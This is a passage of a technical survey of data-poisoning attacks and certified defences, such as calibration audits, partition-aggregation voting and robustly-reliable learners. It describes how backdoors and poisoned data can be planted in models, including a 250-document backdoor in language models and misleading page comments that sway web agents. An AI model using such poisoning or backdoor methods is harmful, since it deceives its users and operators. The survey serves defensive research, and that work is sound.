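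The limit in step 3 has to suit the task, because the loan model under attack had a calibration error of 0.029, lower than the honest age model's 0.067. Legitimate uncertainty can also hide the attack. If the targeted loan applicants were the only ones in their bin, its gap would be about 0.94 − 0.60 = 0.34. The reported gap is 0.11, presumably because applicants with truly uncertain cases fell into the same bin.

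The willow result probably makes detection look easier than it is. Changing the confidence of 1% of the images can change the overall calibration error by at most about 0.02, but the error rose by 0.116. Unless the reference set had a much larger share of willows than the data as a whole, most of the rise came from images the attack was not meant to affect. A more careful attacker might avoid that side effect, and the auditor would then have to rely on the gaps in individual bins.

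The check also depends on several assumptions about the reference set:

- **Coverage.** The set must contain enough people from the targeted group, although the auditor may not know which group that is. A random sample of 1,000 loan applicants would include about 22 from the group in the table. Detection got worse as Rabanser and colleagues removed such examples.
- **Source.** An institution that supplies the set itself can leave the group out. Rabanser and colleagues prefer a set gathered by the auditor that the institution has not seen, which costs more.
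- **Correct labels.** Suppose someone gave wrong labels to about a third of the targeted loan applicants in the set. The measured accuracy for the group would drop from 94% to about 60%, matching the false confidence, and the gap would disappear.

A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent either, because models can be miscalibrated by accident. An institution could also pass while treating the group badly. If it collected too little data about them, the model would often be wrong but also unsure, so it would be well calibrated.

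The time and communication the proof requires limit the method to small models for now. For each reference example, the proof took 0.42 seconds for the loan model, but 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication for the age model. At that rate, a reference set of 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

The adversaries in Mirage and in Zeng and colleagues' attack control the training objective as well as the data. An attacker who can only alter the data can't specify a target distribution, but could approximate one with conflicting labels, because standard training fits the model's probabilities to label frequencies. If 20 copies of a triggered question have the correct answer 5 times and each of five wrong answers 3 times, the best-fitting probabilities are 25% for the correct answer and 15% for each wrong one. Three quarters of those labels would be wrong, so a reviewer might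 notice.

Rabanser and colleagues expect label flips to be harder to tune than Mirage and to risk lowering accuracy. They also cite Lorenz and colleagues (2023), who showed that outsiders can use poisoned data to make a system abstain on many inputs. These unwarranted abstentions overload the people who handle the rejected cases.

### Deleting and repeating data points

In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) studied an adversary who attacks Bayesian inference only by deleting or repeating genuine data records. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over an unknown quantity θ and updates it with data. The resulting posterior distribution gives both an estimate of θ and a measure of the estimate's uncertainty.

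The adversary assigns a whole number wᵢ to each data point xᵢ. A deleted point has wᵢ = 0, an unchanged point has 1, and a point that now appears twice has 2. The posterior becomes

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × Π p(xᵢ | θ)^wᵢ

where p(xᵢ | θ) is the probability of the data point given θ.

Suppose a lender wants to estimate the share of borrowers who repay. It starts with a uniform prior, which treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and has records of ten loans, six of which were repaid. The posterior mean is (repaid + 1) / (total + 2).

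| Data | Repaid | Not repaid | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Two unpaid loans deleted | 6 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Every loan appears twice | 12 | 8 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

Deleting two records changes the estimate but leaves the uncertainty about the same. Repeating every record barely changes the estimate but reduces the uncertainty by a quarter. Although every record is authentic, this added certainty is false because the lender learns nothing new from the copies.

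For harder models, Carreau and colleagues choose the adversary's target posterior and search for the deletions and repetitions of data points that bring the actual posterior closest to it within a fixed budget. In one simulation, they attacked the uncertainty about the slope of a line fitted to 100 points. Changing 25 points doubled the posterior standard deviation, and changing 40 nearly tripled it. Points far from the centre constrain the slope most, so the attack deleted many of them to increase the uncertainty and repeated them to reduce it.

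False certainty was harder to produce. Changing 35 or more points lowered the standard deviation by only about 25% and also moved the estimated slope, which the adversary wanted to leave unchanged.

A much smaller budget reversed the conclusion of a real study. In a trial with 16,560 businesses in Mexico, the posterior mean for the effect of microcredit on profit was −4.71 with a standard deviation of 6.02, so the data gave no good reason to expect a benefit. Changing 20 records, or 0.12% of the data, moved the mean to 6.28 and reduced the standard deviation to 3.22, which made the wrong estimate look falsely certain. The new 95% credible interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43, and a policymaker could easily have taken this as evidence that microcredit works. An extreme outlier in the trial's data probably made the attack easier, since the simulated attacks had little effect on data with little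 noise.

These attacks assume that the adversary knows the data and most of the model, and can edit stored records. Removing duplicates would stop the adversary from repeating records, but it would also discard genuine repeats. The adversary can also still succeed by only deleting records.

A strong prior offered some protection. In a model of house prices, 30 changes to 404 records lowered one coefficient from 3.2 to 0.8 or less under a weak prior, but only from 3.1 to between 1.4 and 1.6 under a strong one. However, the strong prior helped because the analyst already had good information that the adversary couldn't change, and the prior was centred on 3.0, close to the clean answer.

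### Misleading web pages at test time

A calibrated score can also fail when nobody has tampered with the model or its training data. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four models that choose an action on a web page and return a probability for each option without written reasoning. They built 1,440 simple tasks, such as deciding whether A is greater than B when the page lists A as 2 and B as 3. The attacker could change only a comment on the page. In one condition, the comment gave a false interpretation of the page's records, for example that A stands for −2 and B for −3.

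On clean pages, all four models had a calibration error below 4%. With the false readings, a model called Jev 1.13 had an accuracy of 36.60% and a mean confidence of 75.99%. These two figures alone give a minimum for the calibration error. If bin b holds n_b of the N predictions, then

Σ (n_b / N) |acc_b − conf_b| ≥ |Σ (n_b / N)(acc_b − conf_b)| = |36.60 − 75.99| = 39.39 percentage points

The left side is the expected calibration error. The inequality holds because gaps in opposite directions can cancel when added, unless their absolute values are taken first. Li and colleagues report 41.10%, slightly above the minimum, so the model must have been underconfident in a few bins.

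This attack changes the answer, unlike Mirage or Zeng and colleagues' backdoor, and the confidence often stays high enough for the wrong answer to be accepted. Confidence was at least 0.8 on 67% of the tasks that Jev 1.13 got right on clean pages and wrong with the false readings. A stricter threshold would therefore miss many of the errors.

The remedy is also different, because the fault is in the page. Li and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 96 poisoned pages, instructing both to treat outside claims cautiously. The version that answered directly was right 38.54% of the time, while the one that first wrote about 30 tokens of reasoning was right 95.83% of the time. The average delay was 0.29 seconds for the direct version and 1.94 seconds for the one that reasoned first.

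## Counting votes of models trained on separate parts of the data

When one network produces both the label and the score, a single poisoned example can in principle change the label or shift the score by any amount. The certified vote among nearest neighbours limits this effect, but only if the features come from a clean source. Training many models on separate parts of the data gives a similar limit without needing clean data.

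### How the vote works

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the method that most later work builds on:

1. The developer chooses a number of parts, k, and computes a hash of every training example. A hash is a fixed formula that turns the example's content into a whole number. The remainder after dividing this number by k decides which part the example goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values.
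2. The developer trains one model on each part.
3. For a new input, each model votes for a label, and the system returns the label with the most votes. If there is a tie, the label that comes first in a fixed order wins.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to parts in turn, an adversary who inserted one at the start of the dataset would move all the others into different parts and could change every model. Training must also be reproducible, so that the same part always gives the same model. Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part before training and fixed the random seed.

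### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose label a wins with n_a votes and another label b has n_b. Inserting or deleting one training example changes the contents of one part. The other k − 1 parts stay the same, and so do their models. An adversary who makes r insertions and deletions can therefore change at most r votes. In the worst case, each of these votes moves from a to b, which narrows the gap by 2. Label a still wins if the gap was at least 2r, or more than 2r if b would win a tie. The certified radius is therefore

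radius = ⌊(n_a − max over b of (n_b + t_b)) / 2⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and t_b is 1 if b would win a tie against a and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose 250 models classify a photograph, and 180 vote for "cat", 40 for "fox" and 30 for "dog". The gap between the top two labels is 140. If the adversary moved 70 votes from "cat" to "fox", the two would tie at 110. The radius is 70 if "cat" wins ties and 69 if "fox" does.

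An altered example counts as one deletion and one insertion, because its hash may change and move it to a different part. A radius of 70 therefore covers 70 added examples but only 35 altered ones.

The proof holds whatever the poison looks like and whatever the adversary knows. An adversary who knows the hash can put every poisoned example in a different part, but the proof already covers this case. The method therefore satisfies the principle that security should not depend on a secret design. As with the nearest-neighbour certificate, the operator can compute the radius from data that is already poisoned.

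The guarantee holds for any input, so it also covers a photograph containing a trigger. As Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, the guarantee protects against backdoors only if the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

### What the margin measures

The margin is a support score measured in poisoned examples. With a radius of 70, an operator knows that inserting up to 70 poisoned examples would not change the prediction, which a softmax confidence of 0.9 cannot establish. An operator who expects at most 50 inserted examples can abstain whenever the radius is below 50.

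A large radius means that the label is stable, which is different from being correct. If most of the fox photographs in the training data were taken in snow, many of the 250 models might label a cat in snow "fox". The hash spreads the snowy foxes evenly over the parts, so the models share the same bias and the wrong answer could win by a wide margin. (Other methods certify that a prediction is correct, under stronger assumptions.)

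The radius is also misleading if the adversary exceeds the budget. Suppose someone adds 5,000 photographs with a yellow square, all labelled "fox". Each of the 250 parts gets about 20 of them, which may be enough for every model to learn the trigger. A photograph of a cat with a yellow square would then get 250 votes for "fox" and a radius of 125, the highest possible. The certificate is still valid, because removing any 125 examples would not change the label, but the adversary added 40 times as many.

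### Results on standard image sets

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of images of 43 types of traffic sign. The median radius in the table is the budget at which half of the test images are still both correctly labelled and certified.

| Image set | Parts | Training images per part | Median radius | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
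| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

The method works very well on MNIST, where 50 images are enough to train a fairly good model. On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy is a serious problem. With 50 parts, accuracy is roughly 25 percentage points below the 94.9% of the undefended network in Han and colleagues' tests, although that was a different network. In exchange, an operator can certify half of the images against nine insertions, or 0.018% of the training set.

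More parts allow a larger radius, because even a unanimous vote of k models has a radius of at most k/2. But each model then has less data and makes more mistakes, which splits the vote. The best number of parts therefore depends on how many poisoned examples the vote must withstand. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of images are certified against 10 poisoned examples with 50 parts, compared with 44.3% with 250 parts. Against 20 poisoned examples, 19.4% are certified with 50 parts and 34.0% with 250.

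These figures are conservative in that they are calculated as if the adversary could use its whole budget separately on each test image, although poison that changes one prediction may not change another.

### Random samples instead of fixed parts

In bagging, an older technique, each model trains on a random sample of the data, so one example can appear in several samples. Jia, Cao and Gong proved a certificate for bagging at about the same time as Levine and Feizi's work. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) then covered three ways of drawing the samples with one theorem.

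The argument is again about how many votes the poison can reach. Suppose the training set has n examples, each model draws s of them with replacement, and the adversary alters ρ. The share of samples containing at least one altered example is

1 − (1 − ρ/n)^s

In the worst case, all of these votes move from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner's lead must be at least twice their share of the total. With 10 altered examples out of 50,000 and samples of 1,000, that share is 18%, so the lead must be at least 36 percentage points. With 50 fixed parts of 1,000, the 10 alterations count as 20 changes, so the required lead is 80 points. Bagging has an advantage here because an altered example still takes up only one place in the dataset.

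The theorem applies to the vote over all possible samples, but nobody can train that many models. Chen and colleagues instead train a limited number, estimate the vote shares with a margin of error, and abstain if the estimated lead is too small. Each input's certificate then has a small chance of being wrong, so some errors become likely over many inputs.

In practice, methods that use fixed parts have done better against inserted examples than random methods. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, compare published results on CIFAR-10. The fixed-part methods certified more than 46% of test images against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20. The random methods certified less than 40% against 10 and less than 25% against 20, with a 0.1% error rate.

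### Sharing each example among several models

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues propose finite aggregation, which uses each example to train more than one model and involves no randomness in its certificate. The developer splits the data into k × d small buckets and trains k × d models, each on d buckets. Every bucket goes to d models. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data on average, and one poisoned example still reaches 1/k of the models.

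The improvement comes from counting the damage more carefully. With separate parts, the proof has to assume that every poisoned example changes a vote for the winner. When models share buckets, a poisoned example reaches a fixed group of d models, some of which may not have voted for the winner. Suppose k is 50 and d is 16, so there are 800 models. The 16 models that use one bucket give 11 votes to the winner, 3 to the runner-up and 2 to other labels. Poisoning this bucket can narrow the gap between the winner and the runner-up by 2 for each of the 11 votes and by 1 for each of the 2, for a total of 24. Assuming that all 16 models voted for the winner would give 32. For a budget of r, the certificate adds up the damage from the r most damaging buckets and checks whether the gap is large enough to withstand it.

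This raised certified accuracy by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on traffic signs, and left accuracy on clean data about the same. But the developer has to train d times as many models.

### Holding a second round

In the example with 250 models, the 30 votes for "dog" do not protect "cat" against "fox". *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round that uses these 30 models. The two labels with the most votes advance, and every model then votes for whichever of the two it gives the higher logit. If 24 of the 30 "dog" models prefer "cat" to "fox", "cat" wins the second round 204 to 46, and the radius for this contest is 79 instead of 70.

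The adversary now has more ways to change the prediction, so the certificate is harder to compute. Poisoned examples could put both "fox" and "dog" ahead of "cat" in the first round, eliminating "cat". They could also take votes away from "fox" so that "dog" reaches the second round and beats "cat". Rezaei and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples needed for each route and use the smallest bound.

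A run-off needs no extra training. Rezaei and colleagues also applied it to finite aggregation, and they tested a "boosted" version of deep partition aggregation that trains d models with different random seeds on each part and averages their logits to produce one vote per part. The table gives certified accuracy, with d = 16 for the methods that use it.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 parts, 10 poisoned | CIFAR-10, 250 parts, 50 poisoned | MNIST, 1,200 parts, 400 poisoned | Traffic signs, 50 parts, 15 poisoned |
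|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep partition aggregation | 46.4% | 13.6% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| Finite aggregation | 48.9% | 15.8% | 62.4% | 63.8% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off | 51.2% | 20.5% | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Boosted version with run-off | 52.7% | 19.8% | 69.7% | 70.6% |

The paper's headline gain over finite aggregation is much larger, at up to 27 percentage points. It comes from the boosted version on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, which certified 47.6% of images against 20 poisoned examples with d = 32, but 27.5% with d = 16. This result looks anomalous because doubling d barely changed certified accuracy on traffic signs, from 49.3% to 49.6% at the largest budget. The run-off can't explain it, because adding one to the boosted version improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 3.7 points. A more reliable estimate of the gain from the run-off is 3 to 5 points.

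### Measuring how much poison each model can take

All of these proofs assume that a single poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote, which is usually far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation for each model, but only for adversaries who flip labels.

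The method first computes how many flips within a part would make that part's model switch to each of the other labels. It then finds the combination of switched votes that changes the overall result with the fewest flips in total. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 for "cat" over "fox", and ties go to "cat". Four of the models that voted for "cat" must switch for "fox" to win, so the ordinary radius is 3. If the four easiest to switch need 30, 35, 40 and 45 flips, the adversary needs 150 flips in total and the radius is 149.

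On CIFAR-10, the median number of label flips withstood was up to 26.5% higher with ten parts and this calculation than with 1,000 parts and the ordinary certificate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that splitting the data into so many parts may be unnecessary. However, the result depends on the type of network, because their exact calculation is for infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler model that can be analysed mathematically. They also tested ordinary networks with an existing certificate, which they describe as loose, especially when there are more than two classes.

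Label flips are also much easier to defend against. If the adversary can change only the labels, the developer can train one feature extractor on all the images without their labels and share it among the models. Levine and Feizi did this with 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10 and reached a median radius of 392 flips with an accuracy of 89.0%. When the adversary could insert or delete images, the best median radius was nine insertions or deletions. Most of the difference probably comes from the shared features, which are safe only because the images are assumed to be clean.

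### The lethal dose conjecture

The loss of accuracy may be partly unavoidable. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that the more clean data a task needs, the less poison any method can tolerate. If the best possible learner needs n clean examples to predict an input's label reliably, then no learner trained on N examples can withstand more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. For example, if n is 200 and N is 50,000, the limit is some modest multiple of 250.

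The intuition is that a random sample of n examples from such a training set would contain about one poisoned example. The adversary knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and delete examples. The conjecture also excludes learners that ignore the training data, because a program that always answers "cat" cannot be poisoned and is sometimes right.

If the conjecture is true, deep partition aggregation is close to the best possible defence. A developer can split the data into N/n parts of n examples each. If the winning label leads by a constant share of the votes, the radius is a constant multiple of N/n. For example, with 250 parts and a lead of 50 percentage points, the radius is about 62.

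Wang and colleagues prove the same scaling in three simplified settings. In the first, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match k groups to k labels. This takes about k clean examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the training set defeats any learner. In the second, the learner has to memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs. This takes about m clean examples, and poisoning about 1/m of the training set is enough. In the third, the classes are overlapping bell curves.

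They also give a more general argument, based on two possible worlds in which the same input has different correct labels. A learner that is right in both has to tell them apart from the training data. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two worlds' data distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Telling the worlds apart reliably takes at least about 1/δ clean examples. With N training examples, an adversary can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing an average of δ × N of them. So when δ is smaller, the learner needs more clean data and the adversary can succeed by changing fewer examples.

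This argument doesn't prove the conjecture, because 1/δ is only a minimum. A calculation with noisy labels suggests that the conjecture, as stated, can't hold for every task. Suppose the training set contains a million copies of one input, 51% with the correct label and 49% with the wrong one. A learner that takes the majority label needs about 1,100 clean examples to be right three times in four, so N/n is about 900. But the correct label leads by 20,000 in the full set, so the adversary has to insert 20,000 wrong labels to cancel the lead. The ratio of the insertions needed to N/n grows without limit as the labels get noisier, so no constant factor can make up the difference. Two of the three proved settings have no label noise. In the bell-curve setting, the proof gives only a lower bound on the clean data needed.

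*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) raises a different objection, that the conjecture may overstate how much an adversary can reduce a model's overall accuracy. Different test inputs may need different poisoned data, and one poisoned set may not be able to affect them all. The objection matters less for a support score, which concerns one input at a time.

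The practical advice that Wang and colleagues draw from the conjecture holds even if the conjecture is false, because models that need less data allow the training set to be split into more parts at the same accuracy. With stronger data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images, their models matched the original accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on traffic signs. The poisoning budget the ensemble could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs.

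Wang and colleagues also explain why Jia and colleagues' nearest-neighbour vote tolerated more poison than deep partition aggregation. The nearest-neighbour vote compared images by the directions of their edges, so it used prior knowledge about images that the neural networks in deep partition aggregation lacked. When Wang and colleagues instead trained a nearest-neighbour model with the same edge features on each part of the data, the two methods had similar certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

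### Computing cost

Training many models doesn't have to take longer than training one. Each model has less data to learn from, so it can be smaller. Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network's layers by the square root of the number of parts, because computation grows roughly with the square of the width. They tested this on 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

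| Models | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 14.8 seconds |
| 4 | 3.3 hours | 32.1 seconds |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 119.4 seconds |

Training became faster, but classification with 16 models took eight times as long, or about six times as long when the images were processed in larger batches. The guarantee is also small for a dataset of this size, since 16 models can certify a prediction against at most eight inserted images.

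### Could this work for large language models?

The experiments above all used image classifiers. A developer who wanted the same guarantee for a language model trained on web text would need far more models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and certifying a prediction against that many insertions requires at least 500 models that all agree, each trained on 0.2% of the text. Training 500 small models might take no more compute than training one large one, but the small models would presumably be much less capable, and the operator would have to run all of them for every request.

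Free text also has no short list of labels to vote on. The models could vote on one token at a time, and the whole response would be certified if the radius at every token were at least as large as the budget. But wherever several continuations are plausible, the vote would split and the radius would be close to zero. The method is much better suited to tasks with a few fixed answers, such as deciding whether a message is spam.

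Fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model, each on a separate part of a smaller dataset, takes less compute than training every model from scratch. The proof still covers poison in the fine-tuning data, provided the pretrained model stays fixed. It doesn't cover poison in the pretraining data, because a single document there could affect every copy. If the pretrained model has a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, all the copies may vote for the same wrong answer, giving it the strongest possible support. Using pretrained models from different companies would help only if their training data didn't overlap, and the companies probably all collect text from many of the same web pages.

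A small number of separate models might be useful even without a strong certificate. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor and 250 succeeded, almost regardless of the amount of clean text. If 250 documents were spread evenly over ten parts, each model would see only 25, which is probably too few. An adversary who knew the hash could aim all 250 at one part, but would capture only one of the ten votes. Winning a majority would take about 1,500 documents if each model needed 250. The certificate for ten models covers at most five insertions, so the only evidence for nearly all of this protection would be experiments with particular attacks, and a more efficient attack could remove it.

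## Certifying that a prediction is correct

A vote margin certifies only that a label is stable, and a stable label can still be wrong. Stronger certificates guarantee that the label is correct as long as the adversary corrupted no more than a stated number of training examples, but they require an assumption about the true rule that assigns labels to inputs.

### Stability and correctness

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines the weaker certificate in general terms. For each input, a certifying learner returns a label and a number b, and an adversary has to change at least b training examples to change that label, whether or not it is correct. Vote margins are one example of this certificate.

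If a program can learn a class of rules from clean data, another program can provably learn it with certificates even when an adversary poisons the data to target individual inputs. The adversary's share of the data must shrink towards zero as the training set grows; with a fixed share, this fails for some simple classes. The proof uses an ensemble of about √(m × b) models, where m is the number of training examples and b is the number the adversary can corrupt. With a million examples and a budget of 1,000, that is about 32,000 models trained on 32 examples each, so the theorem is of little practical use at that size.

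Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, pointed out that a program that answers "negative" to every input satisfies the definition for any b, because no poison can change its answer. They wanted a certificate that such a program could not give. Their robustly-reliable learner also returns a label and a number b, but the label must be correct if two conditions hold:

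- The true rule belongs to a class of rules that the developer chose in advance.
- The adversary corrupted at most b of the training examples.

The adversary may know the test input, choose which examples to corrupt, and replace their contents and labels. The learner can abstain by returning a negative number.

The idea is much older for clean data, where b is zero. Balcan and colleagues describe their model as a generalisation of Rivest and Sloan's reliable and useful learning (1988) and El-Yaniv and Wiener's perfect selective classification, both of which assume error-free training data. A perfect selective classifier may abstain, but it must never be wrong when it answers.

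### Predicting where all plausible rules agree

The construction is simple:

1. For a given b, the learner considers every rule in the class that makes at most b errors on the training data, which may be poisoned.
2. If all of these rules give the test input the same label, the learner can guarantee that label against b corruptions.
3. The learner returns the label with the largest b for which this works. If the rules that fit the data best already disagree, it abstains.

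The true rule labels every clean example correctly, so its labels can differ from the training labels only on corrupted examples. If there are at most b corrupted examples, the true rule is among the rules that the learner considered. Since all of those rules give the test input the same label, that label is correct.

Suppose each input is a number and each classifier in the class is a threshold that labels everything below it negative and everything above it positive. The training set has negative examples at 1 to 10 and positive examples at 11 to 20. A threshold that labels a test point at 15.5 negative must lie above it, so it mislabels at least the five examples at 11 to 15. If the adversary corrupted at most four examples, the correct threshold mislabels at most four, so it must label the test point positive.

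| Test point | Label | Fewest errors by a threshold giving the other label | Corruptions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Negative | 7 | 6 |
| 10.5 | None (abstains) | 0 | None |
| 12.5 | Positive | 2 | 1 |
| 15.5 | Positive | 5 | 4 |
| 20.5 | Positive | 10 | 9 |

The number for 15.5 can't be higher, because with five corruptions the true threshold might be 15.7 and the adversary might have relabelled 11 to 15 as positive.

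The guarantee can fail if the adversary corrupts even one more example than it covers. Suppose the true threshold is 10.5 and the adversary relabels the six examples at 15 to 20 as negative. The best threshold that still calls 15.5 positive now makes six errors, while a threshold above 20 makes only four. The learner therefore predicts "negative" for 15.5 and guarantees that prediction against up to five corruptions. An operator might notice that every threshold makes at least four errors on this data, which means at least four examples were corrupted if the true rule is a threshold.

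The same happens with a backdoor. Suppose one rule in the class labels photographs by the animal, and another does the same except that it labels any photograph with a yellow square "fox". If an adversary adds 300 photographs of other animals with yellow squares, all labelled "fox", the first rule makes 300 errors and the second makes none. The learner then labels a cat with a yellow square "fox", but its guarantee can cover at most 299 corruptions, so an operator who plans for 300 would reject the answer.

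### The cost of each prediction

To compute b, the learner needs the smallest number of errors that any rule can make while giving the test input a particular label. Balcan and colleagues find this number by ordinary training on the m training examples plus m + 1 copies of the test input with that label. A rule that contradicts the copies makes at least m + 1 errors, so a procedure that minimises errors will avoid it. The learner does this for both labels, and b is one less than the larger error count. In the threshold example, the counts for 15.5 are 0 and 5, so b is 4.

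This requires training twice for every test input, each time on a set about twice the original size, so classifying 10,000 inputs would take 20,000 training runs. Training must also find the rule with the fewest errors. Neural network training does not ensure this, and if it missed the best rule for the other label, the learner's guarantee would be too strong.

### Forcing the learner to abstain

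An adversary who stays within the budget can't make the learner guarantee a wrong label, but can make it withdraw a correct guarantee. If the adversary relabels 13, 14 and 15 as negative, the best threshold on either side of 15.5 makes two errors, and the learner abstains. With only two changes, the adversary can't lower the guarantee for 15.5 below two corruptions.

Balcan and colleagues proved that an input keeps a guarantee of at least b, whatever an adversary with a budget of b does, exactly when every rule that differs from the true rule on at most 2b of the clean training examples labels it correctly. For the input 15.5, the nearest threshold that gives the wrong label differs from the true one on five examples, so the guarantee holds for a budget of two but not three.

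No other robustly-reliable learner can do better. Suppose some rule gives the test input the wrong label and differs from the true rule on 2b training examples. The adversary relabels b of these to fit the wrong rule. The resulting data could equally have come from the wrong rule, with the other b examples relabeled to fit the true rule. A learner that guarantees either label against b corruptions would be wrong in one of the two cases.

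The operator doesn't have the clean data, so Balcan and colleagues also give a test that uses only the observed data. An input is safe if all rules with at most 3b errors on the observed data agree about it. This test is more cautious. For the input 15.5 in the original example, it confirms safety against only one corruption, although the input is safe against two.

### How many inputs get a guarantee

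The number of inputs that get a guarantee depends on how quickly rules start to disagree as they make more errors. The standard test case is a linear separator, which divides the inputs with a flat boundary through the origin. Suppose the inputs have d features and are spread uniformly over a ball. If the adversary corrupts a share η of the training data, the share of inputs with a guarantee is at least

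1 − π√d × (2η + ε)

where ε is a sampling error that shrinks as the training set grows. With nine features, 1% of the data corrupted and ε at 0.1%, this comes to 80%.

The bound gets worse quickly as features are added. With 100 features it drops to 34%, and with 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, it is below zero and gives no guarantee. Even ignoring ε, a guarantee for 80% of inputs with 784 features holds only if the adversary corrupts at most 0.11% of the data, or about 68 of 60,000 examples. Real images are also far from evenly spread over a ball. The method needs a large training set. The general bound on its size is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² times an unspecified constant, where δ is the chance of an unrepresentative sample. For the nine-feature example, that is more than nine million examples before multiplying by the constant.

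Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody had a comparable result for stability when inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere. Suppose there are m training examples with d features each, and an adversary changes up to m/(502√d) of the examples. If the training set is large enough, their learner labels about 99% of inputs correctly and certifies them against that many changes. With a million examples and nine features, the limit is 664 changes. But the learner has to find the separator with the fewest errors, and there is no efficient general procedure for this.

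Balcan and colleagues avoid that search for a broad family of distributions called isotropic log-concave, which includes the standard bell curve in any number of dimensions. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs a training procedure that Awasthi, Balcan and Long designed for untargeted poisoning. This finds a separator whose error rate is at most a constant times η.
2. For these distributions, two separators that rarely disagree must be close in angle. The true separator is therefore tilted only slightly from the one the algorithm found.
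3. The algorithm guarantees the label of any input that is too far from the boundary for such a tilt to change its side. It excludes inputs unusually far from the centre, where a small tilt moves the boundary a long way.

Training takes polynomial time, and each prediction needs little more than a distance calculation. The share of inputs without a guarantee is √d × η, up to constants and logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible.

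The faster algorithm is less general than the original construction. Its guarantee depends on the distribution and holds with high probability instead of always, whereas in the original construction the distribution affects only how many inputs get a guarantee. The faster algorithm also assumes a weaker adversary, who can corrupt only randomly selected examples. This is roughly equivalent to an attacker who can add poisoned examples but can't choose which clean ones to remove.

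### Noisy data and expensive labels

Real training data contains accidental errors, so even the best rule in the class may not fit the clean data perfectly. Balcan and colleagues therefore allow extra errors. Suppose the developer knows that a good threshold may make one error on the 20 clean examples. The learner now considers all thresholds with up to b + 1 errors to guarantee a label against b corruptions, and the guarantee for 15.5 falls from four corruptions to three.

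The guarantee is also weaker. It now ensures only that the label agrees with every threshold that makes at most one error on the clean data. The label can still be wrong, but only where all of those thresholds are wrong too. The developer also has to supply the number of honest mistakes, which is hard to estimate from data that an adversary may have changed.

The method also extends to learners that try to limit how many labels they request. Such a learner goes through the training inputs in order and requests a label only when the remaining candidate rules predict different labels for that input. Its guarantees cover as large a region as those of a learner that requests every label. The adversary can concentrate the poison on the examples whose labels the learner will request, so the learner needs far fewer labels only when the adversary controls a small share of the data.

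### When the class is too flexible

All of these guarantees assume that the developer chose a class that contains the true rule. If it doesn't, the learner may guarantee a wrong prediction. Suppose inputs between 15.2 and 15.8 are negative. No threshold can express this exception, and none of the 20 examples reveals it. The learner still labels 15.5 positive and guarantees that label against four corruptions, but the label is wrong even if no data was corrupted.

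A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule, but the learner loses its guarantees. If the class contains every possible rule on the line, one rule fits all 20 examples and makes an exception for inputs from 15.2 to 15.8, while another fits them without the exception. These rules give different labels to 15.5, so the learner has to abstain on it. The same is true of every other input outside the training set.

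I think this is the most serious objection to the approach, because the models people use are flexible in this way. A large neural network can usually fit its training set perfectly while assigning either label to a new photograph. If the class contains every rule that such a network can express, the learner will almost never answer.

In experiments on several kinds of model, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody found that those with high accuracy on clean data, such as convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. This may be because a model that fits its training data more closely is easier to mislead about a single input. Dropout and an L2 penalty, two common ways of discouraging overly complex models during training, did not reduce this vulnerability.

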